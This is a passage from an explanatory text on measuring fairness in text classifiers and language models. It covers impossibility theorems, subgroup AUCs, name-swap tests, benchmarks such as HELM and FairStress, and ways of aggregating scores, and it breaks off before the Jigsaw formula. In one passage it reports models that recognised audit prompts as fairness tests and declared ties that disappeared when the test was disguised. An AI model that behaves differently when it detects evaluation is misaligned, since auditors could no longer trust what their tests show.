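Because the equation holds within each group, two groups with the same precision and the same true positive rate must have different false positive rates if their base rates differ. Suppose that A's developer required 75% precision and a 90% true positive rate for both sets of comments. The false positive rate would stay at 10% for comments that mention the group, but for the others it would have to be 1/7 × 1/3 × 0.9, or 4.3%. Harmless comments that mention the group would then be 2.3 times as likely to be flagged as other harmless comments, purely because a larger share of the comments that mention it are toxic.

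Chouldechova derived the equation to explain a public dispute about COMPAS, a tool that scores criminal defendants by their risk of reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to have a high-risk label. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, replied that a high-risk label was equally reliable for both groups. Chouldechova checked data on 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both claims were correct. In the data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. With those base rates, equal precision and equal true positive rates would make the false positive rate for Black defendants about 1.6 times the rate for white defendants. The actual ratio was higher, partly because COMPAS also had a higher true positive rate for Black defendants.

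The conflict disappears when base rates are equal. It also disappears when a classifier never flags a harmless comment, because its precision is then 100% and its false positive rate is zero in every group. Such a classifier satisfies both equal precision and equalized odds as long as it misses the same share of toxic comments in each group, even if that share is half. A cautious classifier that flags only blatant abuse may come close to this. Many summaries, such as the one in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), give a perfect classifier as the second exception, which is stricter than the equation requires.

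Adding demographic parity rules out that exception. In a group with base rate p, the share of comments that a classifier flags is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If two groups have the same error rates but different base rates, this share can be equal only when TPR equals FPR, so the classifier flags harmless comments at the same rate as toxic ones. Its precision in each group then equals that group's base rate, so precision differs between the groups. Therefore, when base rates differ, no classifier that flags anything can meet all four definitions.

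### The same conflict in scores

Most classifiers first compute a score between 0 and 1, and label a text positive if the score exceeds a threshold. Someone might hope to escape the conflict by giving moderators the scores and leaving the decisions to them. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict exists in the scores as well. They considered three conditions:

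- Calibration within groups: among the texts of each group that receive a score of, say, 0.3, 30% are truly positive.
- Balance for the positive class: truly positive texts have the same average score in each group.
- Balance for the negative class: truly negative texts have the same average score in each group.

The theorem is that all three can hold only if base rates are equal or the available information permits perfect prediction. A few lines of algebra show why. Let y be the average score of toxic comments and x the average score of harmless ones. If scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of toxic comments in the group, so

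p × y + (1 − p) × x = p, which gives x = [p / (1 − p)] × (1 − y).

If toxic comments have an average score of 0.7 in both sets of the running example, harmless comments must average 0.10 in the group and 0.043 among the others. With two different values of p, x can be equal only if y = 1 and x = 0, which is perfect prediction. The argument doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it also applies to human judgments.

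Kleinberg and colleagues did not recommend any of the conditions over the others. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* suggests choosing one based on how the classifier will be used. Equal rates of missed cases may matter most for a screening test that leads to a second look, and equal false positive rates may matter most for a decision to detain someone. Calibration matters most for a score that a doctor interprets with a single cut-off.

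Some philosophers would drop equal false positive rates as a condition of fairness. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against this measure and explains why it conflicts with calibration whenever base rates differ. Suppose, in comment moderation, that people who mention a certain group often quote slurs or argue about discrimination. More of the harmless comments about the group will be borderline, and a single threshold will flag more of them, even if every score is a fair reading of the text. But a model that has learned to associate the group's name with abuse will also have a high false positive rate for the group, so the rate alone does not distinguish these cases. Checking calibration within the group would help, since the second model's scores would be too high for the share of comments that are really toxic.

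### Settling for nearly equal

The impossibility results concern exact equality, which few developers need. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed precision, the false positive rate and the share of positives missed to each differ slightly between groups. They divided each rate into steps of one percentage point and counted the combinations that satisfied all three limits, across pairs of base rates from 1% to 99%. They found 3,640 combinations with no tolerance and 199,314 with a tolerance of 10 points. A tolerance of 5 points allowed many solutions when base rates differed by less than 20 points, which covers most of the differences they consider common.

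This is consistent with the proof by Kleinberg and colleagues that approximate fairness requires approximately equal base rates or approximately perfect prediction. They did not establish how close the approximation must be, and Bell and colleagues found that it can be fairly loose.

When rates are low, a tolerance in percentage points can allow a large ratio between them. If Classifier A wrongly flagged 35 of the other comments instead of 70, its precision would be 75% for the group and 72% for the rest, and its false positive rates would be 10% and 5%. With equal true positive rates, it would pass all three tests at a tolerance of 5 points, but it would still flag harmless comments about the group twice as often as other harmless comments.

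Toxicity detection is also an unfavourable case, because toxic comments are rare. Bell and colleagues found more solutions for base rates of 40% and 50% than for 10% and 20%, although both pairs differ by 10 percentage points. Their experiments on real data, all of it tabular, were consistent with this. In Ukrainian school exams, one outcome in mathematics applied to 40% of rural and 28% of urban students, and a selection could include anywhere from 5% to 90% of all students and stay within the limits. For an outcome in Ukrainian that applied to 4% of female and 11% of male students, no selection of any size stayed within the limits. The experiments also used the true outcomes to make the selections, so they show that an acceptable set of predictions can exist, but not that a classifier could learn to produce it from a text.

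### Predicting occupations from biographies

The best-known test of equal opportunity in text classification is *Bias in Bios* (De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues, 2019). The classifier predicts a person's occupation from their online biography, as recruiting software might when it searches for candidates. The positive label is an advantage, as in the original definition of equal opportunity, because a surgeon whom the software doesn't identify as a surgeon may never hear about the job.

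De-Arteaga and colleagues collected 397,340 English biographies from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They looked for lines that began with a name followed by a phrase such as "is a nurse", took the occupation from that sentence as the gold label, and deleted the sentence. The dataset covers 28 occupations, from 118,400 professors to 1,406 rappers. Pronouns supplied the gender labels, so the data include only men and women. With 28 classes there is no single true positive rate, so the researchers calculated a gap for each occupation:

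gap = TPR for women in the occupation − TPR for men in the occupation.

Equal opportunity would require a gap of zero in all 28. One of their classifiers, which used only the set of words in each biography, recognised 71% of male surgeons and 54.5% of female surgeons, a gap of −16.5 points. Women made up 14.6% of the surgeons in the test set. Among the surgeons whom the classifier recognised, their share was

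(0.146 × 0.545) / (0.146 × 0.545 + 0.854 × 0.71) = 11.6%.

A recruiter who relied on the classifier would therefore see a field even more dominated by men than the real one.

The pattern held across occupations. In the three kinds of classifier that De-Arteaga and colleagues tested, the correlation between the gap and the share of women in the occupation was between 0.82 and 0.86. The classifiers tended to do worse on women in mostly male occupations and on men in mostly female ones. Training for accuracy encourages this result, because gender is a useful clue to occupation when most surgeons are men and most nurses are women. The researchers also simulated a chain of classifiers in which only the people recognised at one stage went on to the next, and the minority gender's share shrank at every stage.

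Deleting first names, pronouns and titles such as "Mr" reduced the gaps but did not remove them, and the correlation remained between 0.71 and 0.74. Other words still indicated gender, since a separate classifier trained to guess it from the edited biographies was correct as much as 68% of the time on a balanced sample, where chance is 50%. Some of the remaining gap may instead arise because men and women in the same occupation have different specialities or describe their work differently.

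Changing only the name in a biography can separate these explanations. An, Baumler and colleagues (2025) did this in *On the Mutual Influence of Gender and Occupation in LLM Representations*, inserting each of 470 first names into the same 270 biographies per occupation. They tested four open language models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. Llama-3.1-8B recognised dietitians, 93% of whom are women in the data, more often under feminine names (a correlation of 0.68). It recognised pastors, 24% of whom are women, less often under feminine names (−0.55). Since only the names changed, differences in how men and women write cannot explain these results.

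A single figure for all occupations can hide large gaps in individual ones. *Bi-directional Bias Attribution* (2026) tested Llama-3.1 on a reduced version of the dataset and reports an overall gap of 6 points between men and women. But the root mean square of the gaps in individual occupations, an average that gives extra weight to large values, was 28.5 points. Either large gaps in opposite directions cancelled out, or a few occupations had very large ones. Some of these gaps may be due to chance, since rare occupations have few biographies in a reduced dataset.

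The gap in true positive rates is still in regular use. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026), for example, uses it as the main fairness measure for language models trained on synthetic text. *Bayesian Learning to Select Fair Classifiers* (2026) instead measures the share of occupation predictions for one gender that would have to change to match the mix predicted for the other. This extends demographic parity to many classes. By this measure, SmolLM2-1.7B looks much fairer than Qwen2.5-0.5B, with a gap of 13% compared with 28%. But SmolLM2 predicted the right occupation for only 29% of people, compared with 47% for Qwen2.5. Even a perfect classifier would have a gap, because the men and women in the data have different occupations.

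### Measures that need no threshold

All the measures so far except those of Kleinberg and colleagues apply to a classifier's final labels, which depend on the threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both the true and false positive rates, and can widen or narrow the gaps between groups. Developers of a toxicity model often do not know which threshold each platform will choose, or whether a platform will use the scores only to sort comments for review.

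The usual measure of a score's quality is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, or AUC. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold. The AUC equals the probability that a randomly chosen toxic comment has a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. An AUC of 1 means every toxic comment scores higher than every harmless one, and random scores would give an AUC of 0.5.

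AUC is convenient for comparing groups because it does not depend on the base rate. For the same reason, AUC alone cannot be used to infer precision, which varies with the base rate. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026), a study of tools that predict violence, estimates that an AUC of 0.70 corresponds to a precision of about 70% if half of all cases are positive, but only about 10% if 3% are.

Pinned AUC, an early attempt to adapt AUC to groups, is the AUC calculated on a mixture of comments that mention a group and an equal number drawn from the whole test set. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Pinned AUC for Measuring Unintended Bias*, showed that the result depends on the mixture. When they deleted half of the harmless sentences containing the word "gay" from an artificial test set, the pinned AUC for that word rose from 0.87 to 0.91, as if the unchanged model had become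 fairer.

In *Nuanced Metrics*, Borkan and colleagues replaced pinned AUC with three comparisons. The "subgroup" is the set of comments that mention a given group, and the "background" is the rest.

- Subgroup AUC compares toxic and harmless comments within the subgroup. A low value means that the model is bad at telling them apart.
- BPSN AUC ("background positive, subgroup negative") compares toxic background comments with harmless subgroup comments. A low value means that harmless comments about the group have scores as high as real abuse elsewhere, so false positives are likely.
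- BNSP AUC ("background negative, subgroup positive") compares harmless background comments with toxic subgroup comments. A low value means that abuse of the group has scores as low as harmless comments elsewhere, so false negatives are likely.

An invented example shows how these measures work. Three models all score the two harmless background comments at 0.10 and 0.30, and the two toxic ones at 0.60 and 0.80. Their scores differ on four comments that mention the group.

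| Model's fault | Harmless, group | Toxic, group | Subgroup AUC | BPSN AUC | BNSP AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scores for the group too high | 0.50, 0.70 | 0.90, 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| Scores for the group too low | 0.05, 0.15 | 0.20, 0.40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Confusion within the group | 0.35, 0.55 | 0.45, 0.65 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Each AUC is the share of four toxic–harmless pairs that the model ranks correctly. In the first row, the model misranks only one pair, scoring the harmless group comment at 0.70 and the toxic background comment at 0.60. The thresholds that classify the background correctly lie between 0.30 and 0.60, and all of them wrongly flag that harmless comment. In the second row, they all miss the toxic comment at 0.20. In the third, every threshold misclassifies at least one comment within the group.

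The first fault has been severe in real models. Borkan and colleagues tested the Perspective API, a toxicity service from Google's Jigsaw unit, on 77,000 simple sentences built from templates. For sentences containing "homosexual", the first version had a nearly perfect subgroup AUC of 0.98. Its BPSN AUC was only 0.43, so a harmless sentence with the word scored higher than a toxic sentence without it more often than not. Jigsaw retrained the model to reduce the bias, and a later version had a BPSN AUC of 0.91. The results on real comments were worse and varied more between groups.

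A comparison within groups can therefore mislead when used alone, as it did in the COMPAS dispute. The company defended its tool partly by pointing out that AUC was similar for Black and white defendants. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, trained a similar model on the COMPAS data, and its AUC was slightly higher for Black defendants (0.74 against 0.70). They then compared pairs of defendants across groups. In 60% of pairs with a Black defendant who did not reoffend and a white defendant who committed a violent offence, the model correctly ranked the Black defendant as safer. With the races reversed, it ranked 81% of pairs correctly.

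The three AUCs can also miss unfairness. If the first model in the table had instead given the harmless group comments scores of 0.50 and 0.55, all three AUCs would be 1.00, because every toxic comment would score higher than every harmless one. Yet at a threshold of 0.45, which classifies every background comment correctly, the model would flag every harmless comment about the group.

To catch such shifts, Borkan and colleagues added the average equality gap, which compares comments with the same gold label. For toxic comments it is

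½ − P(a random toxic background comment outscores a random toxic group comment),

with an equivalent for harmless comments. Zero means that neither set tends to score higher, and the extremes of −0.5 and 0.5 mean that the group's comments always score lower or always higher. In the example it is 0.5 for both toxic and harmless comments. Borkan and colleagues caution that a non-zero gap is not always a problem, since some thresholds may still sort all the comments correctly. Their measures also miss some differences. In one simulation, scores for a group were much more spread out than for the background, but had the same average and did not overlap between toxic and harmless comments. None of the measures registered it.

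The three AUCs have stayed in wider use than the equality gap. The 2019 Jigsaw contest based its ranking on them, and *Bi-Attention HateXplain* (2026) still uses them to evaluate hate speech classifiers. However, they require a score for every text, and a language model prompted to answer "toxic" or "not toxic" returns only a label unless the developer can read the probabilities behind it. For such a model, and for any platform that has already fixed its threshold, the true and false positive rates for each group show more directly what will happen to people's comments.

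## Tests that change identity words and names

In a perturbation test, the evaluator changes a word or name that indicates identity, runs the classifier on both versions of the text, and checks whether the prediction changes. Unlike every group fairness measure, from demographic parity to subgroup AUC, this test doesn't need a test set with each text labeled by group. Most datasets have no such labels, and raters must read every text to add them.

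### The procedure

1. Choose the terms. They may be pronouns ("he" and "she"), nouns ("Muslim" and "Christian") or first names that are common in different groups.
2. Substitute them. Each text that contains a listed term gets an altered copy, and the rest of the text stays the same.
3. Run the classifier on the altered copies.
4. Count the changed predictions and divide by the number of comparisons to get the flip rate.

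Suppose 400 of 1,000 comments contain a listed term, and 28 predictions change. The flip rate is 28/400, or 7%. Dividing by all 1,000 comments would give 2.8%, which understates the classifier's sensitivity to the terms, because a comment without a listed term cannot flip. Flip rates from two benchmarks are therefore hard to compare unless they use the same term list and the same type of denominator.

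The test needs no gold labels, so a platform can run it on its own unlabelled comments. But if the prediction changes, the test does not show which of the two predictions is wrong.

A simple word list cannot swap identity words reliably because the right replacement can depend on the sentence. For example, "her" should become "his" in "her book" but "him" in "I saw her". Meta trained a model to do the rewriting. It can turn "He likes his grandma" into "She likes her grandma" or "They like their grandma", where the verb changes too.

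### What a changed prediction means

A perturbation test measures whether a word affects the output. Group fairness depends on whether errors are equally common in real texts about each group, and those texts differ in many ways besides their identity words. Two more invented classifiers, C and D, show how much the results of a perturbation test and a group fairness comparison can differ. The test set has 200 harmless comments that mention Muslims and 200 that mention Christians. Both classifiers catch 90% of the toxic comments about each religion, so they differ only in how they treat harmless comments.

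| Measure on harmless comments | C | D |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, comments mentioning Muslims | 30% | 10% |
| False positive rate, comments mentioning Christians | 5% | 10% |
| Flip rate when "Muslim" and "Christian" change places | 0% | 8% |

C ignores religious words but treats "terrorism" as a sign of abuse. Changing "Muslim" to "Christian" never alters its output, so it passes the perturbation test. But people who discuss news about Muslims use the word "terrorism" more often, and C wrongly flags their comments six times as often. The occupation classifiers trained on biographies had a similar fault, since gaps between men and women remained after the researchers deleted names and pronouns.

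D satisfies equalized odds but fails the perturbation test. The word "Muslim" raises its scores, but the comments about Muslims in this test set happen to use milder language, and the two effects cancel out. D flags 20 more comments when "Muslim" replaces "Christian" and 12 fewer when "Christian" replaces "Muslim", a total of 32 flips in 400 comparisons. On a platform where people write about both religions in the same tone, D would wrongly flag more of the comments about Muslims.

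C's fault already affects users, while D's would appear if the texts changed. A developer who has group labels should run both tests. A developer without them can find D's fault but not C's.

The flip rate is also stricter than demographic parity on the same pairs of texts, because changes in opposite directions cancel out under demographic parity but still count as flips.

### Counting unchanged predictions in Dynaboard

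The fairness score on Dynaboard, the model-ranking platform, is the share of predictions that stay the same after such swaps. For gender, Ma and colleagues replaced words that refer to men with words that refer to women, and vice versa. For race and ethnicity, they swapped in names statistically more likely to belong to Asian or Pacific Islander, Black, Hispanic or white people, so "James" might become "Jamal". The table gives their results for the platform's two single-text classification tasks. FastText is older and much simpler than the five classifiers above it, and the majority baseline gives every text the most common label in the training data.

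| Model | Sentiment, F1 | Sentiment, fairness | Hate speech, F1 | Hate speech, fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 76.1 | 94.1 | 81.3 | 83.6 |
| RoBERTa | 73.7 | 93.9 | 80.3 | 85.0 |
| T5 | 73.2 | 93.4 | 76.6 | 86.7 |
| ALBERT | 70.6 | 93.3 | 76.8 | 84.5 |
| BERT | 68.7 | 93.5 | 76.6 | 86.5 |
| FastText | 53.3 | 78.5 | 49.7 | 80.1 |
| Majority baseline | 35.9 | 100 | 54.7 | 100 |

On sentiment, the five newer models' fairness scores are within one point of each other, so they are little help in choosing a model. On hate speech, swaps changed 13% to 16% of these models' predictions, and DeBERTa, which had the highest F1 of the five, had the lowest fairness score.

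The majority baseline scores 100 because its predictions don't depend on the text. The fairness score counts towards a model's place on the leaderboard. FastText was far better than the baseline at classifying sentiment but ranked below it overall, because identity swaps and small changes such as typing errors altered too many of its predictions.

Another problem with the hate speech scores is that the people who built the training data left out abuse of men, straight people and white people, rather than labelling it hateful or harmless. A swap that turns an attack on women into an attack on men therefore gives the classifier a kind of text it wasn't trained on, so Ma and colleagues warn that the test may exaggerate the models' sensitivity. A classifier that lets the altered text through may be following the dataset's definition of hate speech. Penalising it for the changed prediction makes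 sense only if that definition should treat both attacks alike, which is a policy question.

### Accuracy on the worst version in HELM

In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (HELM), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 language models on 16 main tasks. Three of these involve classifying text: the sentiment of film reviews, the toxicity of comments, and a mixed collection. To measure fairness, they altered the test inputs in ways that should not affect the correct answer, either replacing Standard American English words with African American English ones or changing terms that indicate the race or gender of the people mentioned. A model got credit for an input only if it was right on every version, so a classifier that always gives the same answer could not get a perfect score.

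In symbols, let c₀ be 1 if the model is right on the original input and 0 if it is wrong, and let c₁ to cₖ be the same for the k altered versions. Then

accuracy = average of c₀

fairness score = average of min(c₀, c₁, …, cₖ).

A majority baseline scores the same on both, so it gets no reward for ignoring the text. Liang and colleagues write that the altered texts "augment the original test instances", which suggests that the original is one of the versions. If so, the minimum cannot exceed c₀, and no model's fairness score can be higher than its accuracy.

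HELM's best-known fairness result is a strong correlation between accuracy and fairness across all its tasks. OpenAI's text-davinci-002 was the best model on both, and TNLG v2, from Microsoft and Nvidia, was second on both. Liang and colleagues also found exceptions in which the most accurate model was not the fairest. But part of the correlation follows from the definition. If L is the share of a model's correct answers that it loses on at least one altered version, then

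fairness score = accuracy × (1 − L).

Three invented models show what this can do to a ranking:

| Model | Accuracy | Correct answers lost (L) | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 90% | 15% | 76.5% |
| Y | 70% | 10% | 63% |
| Z | 55% | 5% | 52.3% |

X ranks first on fairness and Z last, although identity terms affect X's correct answers three times as often as Z's. Leaving the original out of the minimum would not help much, because the alteration doesn't change inputs that contain none of the listed terms. HELM's correlation is therefore weak evidence that more accurate models treat groups more equally. Publishing L next to accuracy would separate accuracy from equal treatment.

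The worst-version score also ignores flips in which the model gets the original text wrong and the changed version right. Suppose a model misses an abusive comment about women but flags the same comment when the target is a man. This is a clear sign of unequal treatment, and Dynaboard's measure would count the flip, but the worst-version score for this input stays at zero because the model was already wrong on the original.

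### Real dialect data

Liang and colleagues acknowledge that an altered test set cannot reproduce all the ways in which another group's texts differ, because it starts from one group's texts. A sentence with a few African American English words swapped in for standard ones may keep the grammar, topics and rhythm of the original. They therefore measured each group's results directly when a dataset included information about groups.

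One such dataset, TwitterAAE, contains tweets in African American English and in White English. Models predict the text itself and are scored in bits per byte, the average of −log₂ of the probability that the model gives to each byte (roughly, each character). Lower is better. OPT, a 175-billion-parameter model from Meta, had the best results of the models tested. It scored 1.506 bits per byte for White English and 2.114 for African American English, which is 40% higher. These scores correspond to a typical (geometric mean) probability of 35% for the correct next byte in White English and 23% in African American English.

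These figures show that a model can handle one dialect much worse than another even when it is the best available on the two combined. They do not measure classification errors, however, and the two sets of tweets may differ in subject as well as dialect. Liang and colleagues saw consistent gaps of this kind in all the models, wherever they had the data.

Toxicity detection was a partial exception. Most models were about equally accurate on comments that mention Black people and comments that mention white people, though few did much better than chance. OPT, for example, was right on 51.3% and 50.8% of them, respectively. Liang and colleagues then made harmless changes to the comments, such as misspellings, and again scored the worst version of each. OPT's accuracy fell to 8.8% on comments that mention Black people and 24.3% on those that mention white people. This difference appeared only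 when the researchers measured the effect of the changes separately for each group.

### When a swap changes more than identity

Substitution tests assume that the correct label stays the same, but the label sometimes depends on the identity mentioned. "Women belong in the kitchen" repeats a familiar insult, while "Men belong in the kitchen" is merely odd. A statement about giving birth may become false or puzzling if its subject is changed to a man. In spot checks on sentiment, question answering and sentence inference, Ma and colleagues found that swaps rarely affected the information that determines the label. Labels for hate speech are more likely to change, because the target's identity is often part of what makes a sentence hateful. An evaluator can have people relabel a sample of the altered texts, though this makes the method more expensive.

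Word swaps that break a sentence's grammar add noise to the test. Ma and colleagues wanted to include gender-neutral swaps, such as changing "sister" to "sibling" and deleting the words "male" and "female". But in MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, half of the uses of "male" and "female" were nouns, and deleting a noun leaves the sentence incomplete. Switching to singular "they" also requires changing the verb form. Ma and colleagues reluctantly postponed these swaps, so Dynaboard's score did not measure errors that affect nonbinary people.

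Names are a weak signal of race. Many are common in several groups, and even a name that is more common in one group does not establish a particular person's race. If a model does not associate "Jamal" with Black people, getting the same prediction after swapping in that name is not evidence of how the model would treat a text that states the person's race. A name can also suggest age or class, so a changed prediction may not be due to race.

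The test covers only the groups represented in its lists of terms. Dynaboard's racial categories follow American usage, as its developers acknowledge, and leave out distinctions that matter elsewhere. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes mixed evidence on caste in India. In one study, language models shortlisted people with dominant-caste names more often. Another study swapped names associated with gender, caste and region in interview transcripts and detected no significant effect.

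### Telling bias from instability

Some models change their predictions after almost any edit, so the flip rate for identity swaps means little without a comparison to other edits. In Dynaboard's results, typing errors and small paraphrases changed 18% to 23% of the five newer models' hate speech predictions, while identity swaps changed 13% to 16%. The edits differ in size, so the two rates can't simply be subtracted, but much of what the fairness score measures may be a general sensitivity to wording.

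Language models that make decisions about people show the same pattern. In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty tested 11 models on 3,000 short cases from 10 high-stakes fields. The average bias was 2.2% for changes to a person's name or race, 5.8% for changes to their credentials or prestige, and 5.0% for restating the same facts in positive or negative terms.

When a model compares several people at once, the order in which they are listed also matters. Rozado, in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked models to choose between two candidates and found effects of both demographics and order. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026), where five models ranked candidates, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.094 standard deviations, while the largest demographic effect was 0.049. Auditors who always listed the white candidate first could easily conclude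 that a model favored white candidates when it actually favored whoever was listed first.

The same experiment raises doubts about tests whose purpose is obvious. The models declared a tie every time when candidates differed only in their demographics, and also when they differed only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In both cases, when asked an open question, the models described the task as a test of fairness or bias about 89% of the time. When the researchers disguised the comparison, the ties disappeared. The models may have declared ties because they recognised a test or simply because the candidates were otherwise the same, and the experiment cannot separate these explanations. Either way, a tie between two copies of one résumé is weak evidence of how a model would choose between two different people. The disguised comparisons were more informative, and the demographic effects in them were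 still close to zero.

Realistic detail can also bring out bias that a simpler test misses. Earlier work had suggested that a short instruction to avoid bias could eliminate demographic differences in models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, studied leading commercial models and found that such instructions stopped working once the prompt included realistic details about the job.

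### Fairness under pressure

A model's prediction can stay the same when a candidate's race changes, even if its confidence does not. Suppose a model scores the stronger of two candidates at 0.9 when that candidate is white and 0.6 when the candidate is Black, and chooses whoever scores above 0.5. It picks the stronger candidate both times, so a swap test finds no difference. But if an argument for the weaker candidate lowers the stronger candidate's score by 0.2, the score falls to 0.7 for the white candidate, who is still chosen, and to 0.4 for the Black candidate, who is not.

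*FairStress*, released in October 2026 by the non-profit research institute Ai2, tests for this kind of difference. In each of its 300 scenarios, a model chooses between two people. The scenarios cover 29 domains, including hiring, lending, healthcare and criminal justice. In one, the model decides which of two patients should get the last unit of a scarce medicine. In some scenarios one candidate is clearly stronger, and in others the two have strengths that are hard to compare. The prompt may give no information about identity, hint at it, use a name associated with a group, or state the group outright.

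Ai2 then adds a persuasive argument, for example that a senior leader has privately recommended Candidate B. Other arguments appeal to social consensus, supposed evidence, legal risk or historical disadvantage. Each has a matched version that argues the same way for the other candidate, so the test can show whether an argument works better for one group. The combinations produce more than 13 million test cases, or over 43,000 for each scenario. This allows detailed comparisons within a scenario, but all the cases come from 300 scenarios, so they provide less independent evidence than 13 million unrelated cases would. Ai2 also offers a subset of 50,000 cases that takes less compute to run.

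The tests covered open and commercial models, including versions of Olmo, Llama, Qwen, Gemma, Claude and GPT. When the prompts gave no information about identity, the models chose the stronger candidate at nearly the same rate in equivalent versions and split their choices almost evenly in the ambiguous scenarios. This provides a baseline, which Dynaboard's score lacks, and makes general instability a less likely explanation for the differences found when prompts included identity. As the prompts made identity more explicit, the models' behaviour became less even. The same argument was more likely to change a decision when it favoured some groups than when it favoured others. Ai2 also found differences in how the models explained their decisions and in their internal activity.

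FairStress assumes what Ai2 calls symmetric fairness. Under this standard, people who differ only in identity should be equally likely to be chosen, and a well-supported decision should be equally hard to overturn whichever group benefits. Ai2 acknowledges that someone who favours equity over equal treatment might count past discrimination as a reason to prefer a minority candidate.

The disagreement affects some arguments more than others. A senior leader's private recommendation should carry the same weight for every group, so a model that gives it more weight for white candidates is hard to defend. But the claim that employers have historically overlooked a candidate's group is true of some groups and false of others. A model that gives that claim more weight for a Black candidate than for a white one may be reflecting real history, yet FairStress would still count the difference as unfair.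 Separate results for each type of argument would be more useful than a single score.

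## Turning many group scores into one fairness number

A leaderboard needs one fairness score per model, but most fairness tests produce many. A test that computes three AUCs for each of nine identities produces 27 scores, and one that computes a true positive rate for each of two genders in 28 occupations produces 56. An aggregation rule turns these scores into one number, and two reasonable rules can rank the same models in opposite orders.

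### Groups first, then classes

Han and colleagues start from a table with a row for each class, a column for each group and a score in each cell. If the score is the true positive rate, each cell holds the share of texts in that class and group that the model labels correctly. In the small table for classifier B, from the first section, the second row is 100% minus the false positive rate.

| Correct label | Comments mentioning the group | Other comments | Difference |
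|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic | 88% | 88% | 0 points |
| Harmless | 64% | 96% | 32 points |

The first step aggregates over groups within each row. With only two groups, we can take the difference between their scores, which gives 0 and 32. The second step combines the rows, and Han and colleagues found three common ways to do this. Binary aggregation keeps only the positive class, so B's final score is a perfect 0. The mean is 16. The quadratic mean, which squares the differences, averages them and takes the square root, is 22.6. It is higher than the mean because it gives more weight to the worse class.

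Binary aggregation is common in two-class tasks because the positive label is assumed to be the advantageous one. That assumption fails in toxicity detection, where the positive label is "toxic", and all of B's unfairness is in the negative-class row, which binary aggregation drops.

The order of the steps also matters. Suppose a classifier correctly labels 95% of toxic comments and 70% of harmless comments about a group. For other comments, the figures are 80% and 85%. The classifier flags comments about the group too readily, but averaging over classes first hides the difference because both sets average 82.5%. Han and colleagues therefore aggregate over groups first. They argue that averaging over classes within a group mainly measures how well a model handles rare classes.

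### Scores, gaps and ratios

The first step can use each group's score, its gap from the average, or its ratio to the average. Han and colleagues call these quantities basic units. Suppose classifier E has true positive rates of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.70 for three groups, and classifier F has 0.72, 0.71 and 0.69.

| Classifier | Average | Lowest score | Largest gap from average | Lowest ratio to average |
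|---|---|---|---|---|
| E | 0.863 | 0.70 | 0.163 | 0.81 |
| F | 0.707 | 0.69 | 0.017 | 0.98 |

E is slightly fairer by the lowest score, a measure that reflects Rawls's concern for the worst-off and ignores how well the other groups do. F is much fairer by gaps or ratios, although it scores lower than E for every group. A developer can shrink a gap by making the model worse for the groups it serves best, a problem philosophers call levelling down. But the lowest score can miss a rise in inequality. It would stay at 0.70 even if E's two better groups rose to 0.99.

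The right unit depends on what the errors do. If missed abuse drives people off a platform, the third group gains nothing from F's equality. If employers use the classifier to choose between people from different groups, the gap itself is the harm because it gives one group an advantage over another.

Ratios, such as the one used in the 80% rule, suit people who think of inequality in relative terms. In the version Han and colleagues describe, each group's rate must be at least 80% of the average, and E passes with 81%. If the rule instead compares the lowest group with the highest, E fails, because 0.70 is 74% of 0.95. The claim that a classifier "passes the 80% rule" is therefore ambiguous unless the paper names the comparison.

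After choosing a unit, an evaluator still has to choose how to combine the group scores. For E, the average gap is 0.11, the largest gap is 0.16, and the difference between the highest and lowest rates is 0.25. Published papers use all three as measures of "the" gap.

### The generalized mean

Many of these rules are special cases of one formula, the generalized mean. For n positive numbers v₁ to vₙ and an exponent p, it is

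M_p = [(v₁^p + v₂^p + … + vₙ^p) / n]^(1/p).

With p = 1 it is the ordinary average. As p rises, the large values count for more, and in the limit M_p is the maximum. As p falls, the small values count for more, until M_p is the minimum. Classifier E's three rates give:

| Exponent p | Generalized mean of 0.95, 0.94 and 0.70 |
|---|---|
| 1 (ordinary average) | 0.863 |
| −1 (harmonic mean) | 0.846 |
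| −5 | 0.810 |
| −20 | 0.739 |
| −∞ (minimum) | 0.700 |

Raising each rate to the power −5 gives 1.29, 1.36 and 5.95. Their average is 2.87, and 2.87 to the power −1/5 is 0.810. The worst group contributes more than two-thirds of the sum.

The exponent also determines how much the mean rises when a developer improves each group's rate. At p = −5, raising the worst group's rate by one point adds about 0.8 points to the mean, while doing the same for the best group adds about 0.13. With the ordinary average, either change would add 0.33 points, and with the minimum, only raising the worst group's rate would change the score.

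The exponent p should be positive for gaps, where a large value is bad. Han and colleagues use p = 1 over groups and p = 2 over classes in their comparisons, so that very unfair classes count more. No value of p is correct in general. A benchmark's designers have to decide how much improvement for well-served groups they would give up to help a badly served one, and choose p accordingly.

### The 2019 Jigsaw contest

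Jigsaw had to make this decision when it ran a public contest on Kaggle, a website for machine-learning competitions. Borkan and colleagues at Jigsaw had warned in their paper on the three group AUCs that a single metric was likely to hide essential information. But Jigsaw had to rank the entries, so it combined the AUCs into one score.

Contestants trained their models on 1,804,874 comments and submitted toxicity scores for others. According to Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for Jigsaw Unintended Bias in Toxicity Classification*, there were two test sets of 97,320 comments each, one for a public ranking and one for a private one. Khan (2023), in *Determination of toxic comments and unintended model bias minimization*, gives the formula:

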